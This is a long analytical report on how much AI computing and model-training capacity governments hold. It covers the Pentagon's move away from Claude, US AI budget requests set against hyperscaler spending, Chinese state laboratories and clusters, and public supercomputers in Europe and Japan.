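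Michael estimated that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, about six months after the designation. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Maven targeting system and other Palantir software had switched months earlier, and their users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

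In the Pentagon's move away from Claude, installing a different model was quick, but getting security approval for each replacement and rebuilding the software and habits that had formed around Claude was slow. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take many months. A government-built model would have to go through similar steps after training.

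Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to have several suppliers. This protects the Pentagon if one company withdraws or falls behind, but it would help much less if a law or international agreement stopped all the companies from developing new models. The NSA's exception for Mythos shows how hard it can be to give up a leading model, even when the government has formally labelled its developer a risk.

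### Hosting, adapting and training

Reports of "military AI models" or "government AI" can refer to hosting a finished model, adapting an existing one or training one from scratch. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

| Work | Known examples | Who trained the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a general-purpose model | Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on military networks; OpenAI models on Venado | Commercial labs |
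| Adapting a general-purpose model | Start-ups that fine-tune open-weight models for military use | The developers of those models |
| Training a specialised or small model | Projects on MITRE's cluster | MITRE and the agencies it works with |
| Training a large general-purpose model from scratch | None publicly known | – |

No US intelligence agency or military service is publicly known to have trained a large general-purpose language model from scratch. MITRE, a contractor, comes closest. It has been training foundation models (broad models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for government use since 2024, but with 248 chips it would have needed centuries to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

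Start-ups that work for the military face similar limits. Smack Technologies, founded by former military personnel, raised $32 million to build what it calls a "frontier lab for national security", with training data drawn from military expertise. At the chip-rental prices used earlier, that sum would cover 2 to 4 per cent of the computing cost of a run like Grok 4's. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, said they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". These companies take open-weight models and make them usable on classified networks or in the field.

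The military has reason to want this kind of model, because commercial frontier models normally run in large data centres, which troops may be unable to reach once an enemy cuts their communications. Williams argued that a model 85 per cent as capable would be more useful if it kept working on a damaged network. The lack of a military frontier model may therefore reflect what commanders have asked for as well as what the Pentagon could build.

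Other decisions in 2026 favoured outside suppliers. A presidential memo in June told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The NSA is seeking access to models from many developers. ExecutiveGov lists several forms this access could take, including using a company's service and installing a model on government-controlled computers.

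US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that the command is spending the money on trials of commercial AI and on infrastructure for switching between models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the system should even be able to run an open-source model made in China if operators wanted one.

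## How do government AI budgets compare with private spending?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecasts for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. The largest known US government request for AI computing is $46 billion for fiscal 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had provided the money.

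A government budget figure can refer to money that the president has requested, that Congress has appropriated, that an agency has obligated by signing a contract, or that the agency has paid out as the work is done. Money can take a long time to move through these stages. A 2025 law gave defence an extra $156.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having obligated only half of such funds almost a year later. The company figures are much closer to money spent, since the four companies had already paid out over $515 billion by the end of September.

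| Budget | Amount | Period | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | As of July 2026 | Federal commitments | AI for science, mainly at the national laboratories |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Request | Data centres, chips and their operation |
| National Intelligence Program | $81.9 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Request | All national intelligence work, including staff and satellites |
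| Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure | $720–740 billion | Calendar 2026 | Mostly spent | Data centres and chips worldwide, plus other long-lived assets |

The Genesis Mission is only part of civilian AI research, which many agencies fund. Even if the other agencies spent several times as much, the total would be small compared with the company figure. The intelligence total overstates spending on AI, because AI is an unknown fraction of it. The only AI sum that has become public is the intelligence agencies' $9 billion request for computing capacity. The armed forces also have a separate intelligence budget.

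Not all of the companies' spending is for AI either. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put AI at about 75 per cent of spending by these four companies and Oracle. At that share, the four would spend about $550 billion on AI in 2026, 12 times the Pentagon's request.

The periods don't match exactly, because fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027. Most of it falls in calendar 2027, when the companies plan to spend even more. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $241 billion in 2024, $777 billion in 2026 and a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

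### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's main proposal is the AI Arsenal, a $29.5 billion plan for government-owned data centres and chips. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon would build "hardened" SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites at once and fill them with an "initial fleet" of AI chips and supercomputers. It wants to stop paying for scattered clusters bought by separate offices. An official said the new infrastructure would also support AI in the rest of the federal government.

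Press reports have given the cost as $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion or $46 billion. All three figures are correct, but they cover different parts of the same request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's name for DOD, lists three entries under "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure":

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
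| Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense (the AI Arsenal) | $29.5 billion |
| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
| Operation and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

The budget lists the $29.5 billion under the general title "Major Equipment", and only the $4.2 billion equipment line carries the program's name. This is probably why Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treated the $4.2 billion as the whole program. The article also found that the line had received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

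The comptroller's description says the $46 billion would pay for government-owned machines, facilities that contractors own and operate, regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, and computers in containers that troops can move. The regional centres would support a "strategic training core", which is the clearest hint in the public budget that the Pentagon wants to train models at scale, though the document does not specify which models or how large.

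### Why the money depends on a party-line bill

The Pentagon asked for about $1.1 trillion through the regular annual process and another $350 billion through reconciliation. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The administration put all $46 billion for AI infrastructure in the reconciliation part, so a regular defence bill that followed the request would contain none of it.

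President Trump began demanding the $350 billion in June. In July, House Republicans proposed a framework with only $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the Congress that begins in January. On 12 November, Trump urged Senate Republicans to act "IMMEDIATELY" (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026).

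On 18 November the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, called it an open question whether his party had the votes for the bill, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", and that any smaller one would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). The AI request would take more than three-quarters of the House's $60 billion, so much of it would probably go unfunded even if a reduced bill passed.

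Senators have moved some of the reconciliation request into the regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the transfer at nearly $69 billion. Its summary lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $5.7 billion for F-35 aircraft and $3 billion for drones. That leaves about $10 billion of the transfer, so the Senate draft could cover at most about a third of the AI Arsenal.

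In June, the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no dedicated money in it for the AI software that the president's directives required. Lackey works for a company that sells such software, but the gap he describes fits the rest of the record, in which the costs of war and munitions took priority over AI in 2026.

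Even if Congress approved the AI Arsenal in full, one-time funding would suit it badly. The Senate committee objects to funding long-term programs this way, partly because when Congress misses its deadline and temporarily extends the previous year's regular funding, reconciliation programs get no extension. One-time funding is a particular problem for a computing program, because the computing needed at the frontier grows so fast that the Pentagon would need another large sum soon after the first chips arrived.

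### How much computing would $29.5 billion buy?

At Colossus 2's price of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, $29.5 billion would pay for about 915,000 H100-equivalents, or 360,000 GB200 chips.

A second estimate uses figures from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*. They assume that 80 per cent of the cost goes on hardware and the rest on everything else. In 2025 a dollar spent on H100s bought 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and they expect this to improve by 30 per cent a year. For purchases in 2026:

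$29.5 billion × 0.8 × (2.2 × 10^10) × 1.3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP per second

That is about 680,000 H100-equivalents, or 270,000 GB200 chips. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, since hardened buildings with SCIF accreditation should cost more than a commercial site. The chips would need about 680 to 1,060 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead.

If all this hardware were in one place, a 100-day run at 25 per cent utilisation would perform between 1.5 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is three to four times as much as Grok 4's run and slightly above Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026. The AI Arsenal is therefore the only public US defence proposal large enough to pay for a frontier-scale training cluster. But the Pentagon wants several sites, and it would use much of the hardware to run models rather than train them. The whole fleet would have only about 40 to 50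 per cent of the compute OpenAI had available at the end of 2025.

Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, or about $165 billion on AI if the 75 per cent share applies to it. At equal prices, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would buy 18 per cent as much computing as Amazon adds in a year, or a little over two months' worth. The share may be lower, because Amazon designs some of its own chips and probably pays less for them. In the third quarter, the four companies together spent $29.5 billion on capital projects about every 13 days.

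### Could a government simply outspend the companies?

People who think a government could fund frontier AI itself often point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP at its peak, and that NASA received about 0.8 per cent at the peak of Apollo. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

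The companies have already reached that scale. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI investment at about 0.8 per cent of GDP, which is about level with Apollo at its peak and twice the Manhattan Project. It puts investment in computing as a whole at about 1.5 per cent, compared with an average of 0.7 per cent before the boom. Epoch AI puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, which would be nearly twice the Apollo peak, but this figure appears to include all computing infrastructure, such as ordinary office computers and servers.

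Even the 0.8 per cent is approximate. Epoch AI counts computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI investment, so it may include some purchases unrelated to AI. The comparison also leaves out the companies' research salaries, whereas the historical figures cover all of the two programs' spending.

A government AI project on the scale of Apollo could outspend any one company. Its budget of $244 billion a year would slightly exceed Amazon's planned spending for 2026. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at $122 billion, would spend less than Meta, which expects to spend at least $135 billion. Both budgets would be far below the four companies' combined total.

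Berg and Ho were more optimistic in July 2025. They calculated that three years of Apollo-scale spending would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. That was about 300 times larger than the largest run when they wrote. They assumed 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. More importantly, they assumed that the project would pool the private sector's chips under one organisation. They estimated that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and move progress forward by about a year.

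Berg and Ho's result is therefore better evidence for what a government could do by taking over the industry than for what it could do by competing with it. A government cannot quickly add chip factories, however much it spends, so trying to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips while the companies were still buying would push up prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their calculation. A law that stopped the companies from buying would largely remove this obstacle.

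### How the companies pay

The companies have paid for most of the expansion from the profits of their existing businesses, such as online shopping, advertising and cloud computing, but this is becoming harder. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest hyperscalers was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23 per cent. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's operations generated $148.5 billion in cash over the 12 months to March, but only $1.2 billion remained after capital spending, according to The Next Web (2026).

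The companies have therefore turned to investors, increasingly borrowing, selling shares and leasing equipment (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and Amazon sold bonds. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Investors provide the money because they expect AI to earn it back. If they lost that confidence, the companies would have to cut spending quickly.

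A secret program cannot raise money by selling access to its models or issuing shares. But the US Treasury can borrow more cheaply than any of these companies, and a program that lawmakers support does not have to make a profit. Politics is the main limit on its funding. A company's board can approve another $50 billion because customers are waiting for capacity, but a secret program has to persuade a few officials and lawmakers to provide the same amount, in competition with satellites, missiles and troops.

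### How much could a secret budget hold?

Governments can usually hide what they spend money on more easily than how much they spend. The US government publishes its total spending on defence and national intelligence, so the cost of a secret program has to fit within those totals. The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would take up 36 per cent of the National Intelligence Program's budget. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost one and a half times that entire budget.

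Spending in the single-digit billions is much easier to hide. The Department of War's request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with no public explanation beyond a plan to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". If the Pentagon spent all of that on a cluster, it could buy 55,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than El Capitan has, though nothing public suggests it plans to. The department also requests $7.7 billion for satellites that track aircraft and withholds almost all the details. The Pentagon also failed its ninth audit in 2026. Poor accounts would make a hidden program harder for outsiders to find, though they are not evidence that one exists.

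A secret budget line of $7.7 billion could buy a cluster capable of repeating Grok 4's training run in about 100 to 130 days. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year and chips improved by 30 per cent a year, the program would need about $24 billion of new hardware in its second year and $91 billion in its third to keep pace with the frontier, even if it kept all its old chips. The third-year spending would exceed the entire budget of the National Intelligence Program.

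Frontier growth may well slow, because the companies' spending is growing by only 70 per cent a year. At that rate the secret program would need about $22 billion in its third year, a little over a quarter of the intelligence program's current budget. A government might hide the cost by spreading it across many defence and intelligence accounts, but it would have to take the money from other programs or explain to Congress why the totals had risen.

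## What could the Chinese state build without its AI companies?

The Chinese state funds several laboratories that train and publish large language models, on a larger scale than any US national laboratory has done openly. But these laboratories built their strongest recent models from models that Alibaba, an internet company, had already trained. The state also has many AI chips, spread across many sites and owners.

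### The laboratories and their models

Most of these laboratories have close ties to a city or province. Local governments back Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Zhejiang province set up Zhejiang Lab with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than a hundred institutes, is a national body.

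BAAI drew attention first, when it announced Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison made Wu Dao look stronger than it was, because it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Tang Jie, who led the project, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai, whose models have since overtaken those of the state laboratories on many tests.

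PengCheng Mind is the best-documented large model that a state laboratory pre-trained itself. Peng Cheng Laboratory lists it at 201 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software. Huawei made both the chips (Ascend 910A) and the main software. The laboratory ran 48 copies of the model in parallel and divided each copy among 72 chips, which implies about 3,456 chips in total. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AuroraGPT, the training took:

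6 × (2.01 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 20 times the training compute of an early AuroraGPT model, but less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's. The model dates from around 2023, so it is a poor guide to what the laboratory could do now.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest recent record, and its Intern models show how much it relies on Alibaba. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory started with Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-235B, added components for images and scientific data, and trained the combined model on another 5 trillion tokens. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters. The model has 512 "experts" and uses eight at a time, which amounts to about 22 billion active parameters, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai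 AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

The trillion-parameter model was a much smaller project than its size suggests. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory made it by copying and expanding the experts in Intern-S1, then trained it on 6 trillion more tokens. This extra pre-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what PengCheng Mind used.

The next generation was built the same way. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the laboratory's own description of a model with 35 billion parameters, confirms that the model started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) does not name the starting model for the largest version, which has 397 billion parameters. That was probably also Qwen3.5, since Alibaba offers a version with 397 billion parameters.

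| Institution | Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Wu Dao 2.0, 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Its own training |
| Peng Cheng | PengCheng Mind, about 2023 | 201 billion | Its own training, building on its earlier PanGu-α |
| Zhejiang Lab | GeoGPT, for earth science | About 70 billion | Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | SpikingBrain, 2025 | 7 and 76 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
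| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1, 2025 | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1-Pro, February 2026 | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S2-Preview-397B, August 2026 | 397 billion | Probably Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |

A laboratory can do original research by building on someone else's model. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the internal design of a Qwen model so that it could process very long texts with less computation, and trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. But such work gives a laboratory little practice in pre-training a large model from scratch, which is the most expensive step.

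### How the latest state model compares

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Intern-S2-Preview-397B against four leading Chinese company models and three American ones. The table compares some of its scores with those of the best company model from each country.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Best Chinese company model | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 87.8 (Qwen3.5) | 91.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
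| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 69.9 | 54.8 (Qwen3.5) | 75.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2026) | 91.6 | 92.5 (GLM-5.2) | 97.1 (GPT-5.5) |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 49.1 | 52.0 (GLM-5.2) | 56.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Carrying out a research project (ResearchClawBench) | 18.4 | 23.4 (GLM-5.2) | 21.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Predicting crystal structures (MP20) | 67.9 | 8.4 (Kimi K2.7 Code) | 16.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

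The state model is close to the best Chinese company models on general tests, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. It trails Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on programming and long research tasks, which matter more for a general-purpose model than short questions. The American column understates the frontier because it omits Anthropic's Mythos 5, which already existed when the laboratory published these results.

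The huge lead on crystal structures comes mostly from specialised training. MP20 supplies over 27,000 training examples, and general-purpose models have usually had little training on such tasks. The laboratory's earlier work shows the same effect in biology, where Intern-S1-Pro was trained on the same underlying data as the specialised model it was compared with. These results support the laboratory's aim of building models for science, but they provide little evidence about general ability.

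The laboratory also drew on other developers' work in the later stages of training Intern-S2-Preview. It taught the model to reason by training it on worked solutions from Intern-S1-Pro and "other leading open-source models", which is a form of distillation.

### How much compute does the state control?

China's total AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). If this figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics of this kind usually do, the total equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, twice the size of Colossus 2. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the total is about the same size as Colossus 2.

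This total includes chips held by Alibaba and other private companies, and no official figure separates them from the state's. If state bodies and state-owned companies held a fifth of the total, they would have up to 440,000 H100-equivalents. If they held half, they would have up to 1.1 million. The true share could lie outside this range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an outside count, suggests a weaker position for China overall. It found about 15 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset in China in early 2025, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States.

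The state's computing capacity has several owners. Cities and provinces have built their own computing centres. The "East Data, West Computing" program, which began in 2022, encourages new data centres in western regions with cheap land and electricity. The three big telecom operators are also state-owned. China Telecom runs an AI computing centre in Tianjin (Xiong, 2026, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*). *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China Mobile is developing gigawatt-scale parks. A full gigawatt would match Colossus 2 in power, though a park's electricity supply can be ready long before it has the chips to use it.

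The national supercomputing centres are another group. Their LineShine machine in Shenzhen ranked first in the world in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflops on the TOP500's 64-bit test. It has about 45,000 general-purpose processors, with 13.79 million cores in total, and no AI accelerators. On a test that allows lower precision, it reached 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the ranking might be better evidence of China's wish for self-sufficiency than of its standing in AI.

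Before LineShine, China had not submitted a machine to the TOP500 since 2019 (Harold, 2026, *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*). Scientists still learned of at least two other exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from research papers and talks. Both were designed mainly for simulation and are older than LineShine, so they probably add little to the country's capacity for training language models.

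A much better machine for AI training is in Zhengzhou, at the core node of the national supercomputing network. It uses accelerators from Sugon, a company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2026 the site grew from 30,000 to 60,000 chips, Chik reported in the South China Morning Post. In July China launched its first domestic cluster with 100,000 accelerators in the same city, according to ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026).

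Its speed can be estimated from a smaller Sugon system. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* puts that system's 10,240 accelerators at just over 5 exaflops, so 100,000 similar ones would reach about 49. The table uses the same method as the earlier estimates for the US machines. It also includes Cloud Brain III, which Peng Cheng Laboratory is expanding to 16 exaflops, according to LabIndex, an unofficial directory.

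| System | Peak (exaflops) | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 11 at 16-bit | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0.05 |
| Cloud Brain III, target | 16 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.07 |
| Zhengzhou cluster | About 49 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| All AI computing in China, June 2026 | 2,185 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 9 |

On this estimate, the Zhengzhou cluster would be about 12 to 29 months behind the commercial frontier. It could still repeat the pre-training of Qwen3-235B in less than a week. A shortage of chips alone therefore can't explain why state laboratories keep starting from Alibaba's models. The laboratories probably gain more from Alibaba's data and experience than from the computing time they save.

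### Why scattered chips do not make one cluster

The last row of the table describes chips that nobody could use as one machine. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 16-bit precision, a full set of the updates that chips combine after each training step is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 400 gigabits per second would take 40 seconds, but a training step often takes only a few seconds or tens of seconds, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

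Distance alone would not necessarily prevent such a run. Companies have trained models across several sites connected by very fast links, and researchers have developed methods that let sites exchange updates less often. Both approaches are much easier when one organisation controls all the sites and uses the same chips in all of them.

Chinese centres have bought accelerators from Nvidia, Huawei, Sugon and other makers. Each type needs its own software, and in a mixed cluster the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Mixing chips would also create more small numerical mismatches, which can make reinforcement learning unstable. While developing Intern-S1-Pro, Shanghai AI Laboratory had to remove tiny mismatches between its program for generating the model's answers and its program for training on them.

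The national computing network's platform connects the computing services of 31 provincial-level regions, and Xinhua reports that it has more than 10,000 business users and 200 providers. A company in Shanghai can use it to rent spare capacity in Inner Mongolia. This works well for thousands of separate small jobs, but it doesn't combine the regions' computers into a single training cluster.

Spare capacity was a serious problem in 2025, when press reports said customers were using only 20 to 30 per cent of the computing power at many newer centres. Local governments had often built centres before looking for customers, in places too far from users for fast services and with too few chips for large training runs. By July 2026 the market looked tighter, and the chipmaker MetaX reported more demand than it could meet, with orders reaching into the next year. But the poorly placed centres may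 still have spare capacity, because customers can order new chips while old ones sit idle.

Even a single site becomes harder to run as it grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Chinese makers are trying to simplify construction with "supernodes", groups of chips joined by very fast links. A Sugon vice-president predicts in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that these will become standard building blocks. But Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* reports that most supernodes in use have fewer than 100 chips. It also quotes an industry figure who thought that China could build clusters of about 10,000 chips but would find it far harder to keep the network stable over long periods as clusters approached 100,000. The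 Zhengzhou launch shows that Sugon can install that many. Getting all of them to work on one model for months is harder, and no published training run has yet shown that they can.

### The limits of chip supply

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

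SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's AI chips. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, so it has to build up those patterns in several passes on older machines. This takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese memory makers are trying to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory, but they started years behind the leading Korean firms.

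Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to press reports from autumn 2025. At roughly 0.8 of an H100 each, they would equal about 480,000 H100s, less than half the computing power of Colossus 2. Other Chinese firms make AI chips too, and Huawei may have missed or exceeded its plan. A state program would have to take these chips from the companies that want them.

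Chinese chips are good enough to train large models. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent utilisation, which is within the normal range for pre-training. However, not all state laboratories have switched to Chinese chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory almost certainly trained its Intern-S1 model on American chips, because it used software written for Nvidia's H100 generation.

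Export controls have more clearly limited the size of China's AI clusters than prevented China from building them. Harold concludes that the controls failed to stop China from building a supercomputer but have so far stopped it from building an AI supercomputer. The second claim is too strong given the Zhengzhou cluster, which launched a month after he wrote. It has roughly 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the numerical precision Sugon used for its figure, which makes it comparable to El Capitan.

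### What the army uses

Chinese military researchers have published work on adapting other developers' models. In 2024 a group that included researchers from the Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions built on Meta's open-weight Llama. The National University of Defense Technology has deeper experience with hardware, since it designed the Tianhe supercomputers.

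Procurement notices suggest that the army later turned to Chinese models. Journalists who examined army tenders from 2025 found about a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received. Tenders also don't cover work that military laboratories do in secret with their own staff.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The tenders are compatible with this because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and a contractor can install one on a military network without the developer's help or permission.

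An army with its own copy of a model also avoids the trouble the Pentagon had with Anthropic, though it still depends on companies for better versions.

### Does the line between state and company matter?

Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could take over its AI companies overnight. If they are right, Alibaba's lead over the state laboratories would hardly matter, because the party could order the company to share its unpublished models, or assign its engineers to a state project.

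The Cairo Review calls this claim partly true but mostly misleading. The party already influences companies through security reviews, model registration, government contracts and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize them. It could also make a private lab serve national aims without changing its ownership. The best companies depend on young researchers, outside investors, customers and freedom to experiment. A lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state chips.

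The Intern models support the more cautious view, at least in peacetime. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built them on weights that anyone could download, and it competes with Alibaba in its published tests. If the state treated Alibaba as a branch of government, the laboratory would probably have received Alibaba's best internal models. Closer cooperation could exist in secret, but the Intern models could have been built without it.

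The boundary between state and commercial hardware is much less clear. Sugon is affiliated with a state academy, Huawei reportedly made the processors in LineShine, and state-owned telecom operators rent computing power to private customers. The government would find it easier to redirect chips than to reproduce the skill of a good research team.

What the Chinese state could build therefore depends on how much of the private sector it uses. With only its own laboratories, it can produce strong scientific models and stay close to the best Chinese open-weight models as long as companies keep releasing them. If the releases stopped, it could pre-train a model itself, but with the compute of its largest known AI cluster, that model would probably be one to two years or more behind the frontier. If the state directed the companies' staff and chips, it could come close to what those companies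 achieve now, but China's chip supply would still limit it.

The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider formally taking over its AI companies only in exceptional circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan or evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. It predicts that even then, the state would first tighten licensing, compel access and issue direct instructions.

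## What have public supercomputers and state-funded models in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Gulf achieved?

Governments outside the United States and China have built some of the world's fastest scientific computers and paid for several large language models trained from scratch. None of these models has reached the frontier. Since 2023, the strongest ones with published figures have each used between 2 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest company training run grew about 24-fold.

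### The machines

| Machine and location | Operator | H100-equivalents | Cost | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | 24,000 | €500 million | September 2025 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,752 | About 100 million francs | September 2024 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | AIST, a state research institute | 6,100 | – | January 2025 |
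| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | University of Bristol | 5,400 | £225 million | July 2025 |
| Fugaku, Japan | RIKEN, a state research institute | 2,200 | About ¥130 billion | March 2021 |
| Dawn, United Kingdom | University of Cambridge | 900 | – | Early 2024 |

Together these machines have about 49,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than El Capitan and about 4 per cent of Colossus 2. The figure for Alps covers only its main group of AI chips, and the figure for Dawn leaves out a later expansion.

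The EU and Germany each paid half the cost of JUPITER, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*. It belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers. At the opening, the Jülich centre's director said researchers could now train "the most complex AI models", according to EuroHPC JU (2025). But xAI had released Grok 4 two months earlier, and repeating Grok 4's training run would have taken all of JUPITER about 16 months, even at 8-bit precision and 25 per cent utilisation. JUPITER could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which puts it 12 to 29 months behind the frontier of late 2026 and level with China's Zhengzhou cluster.

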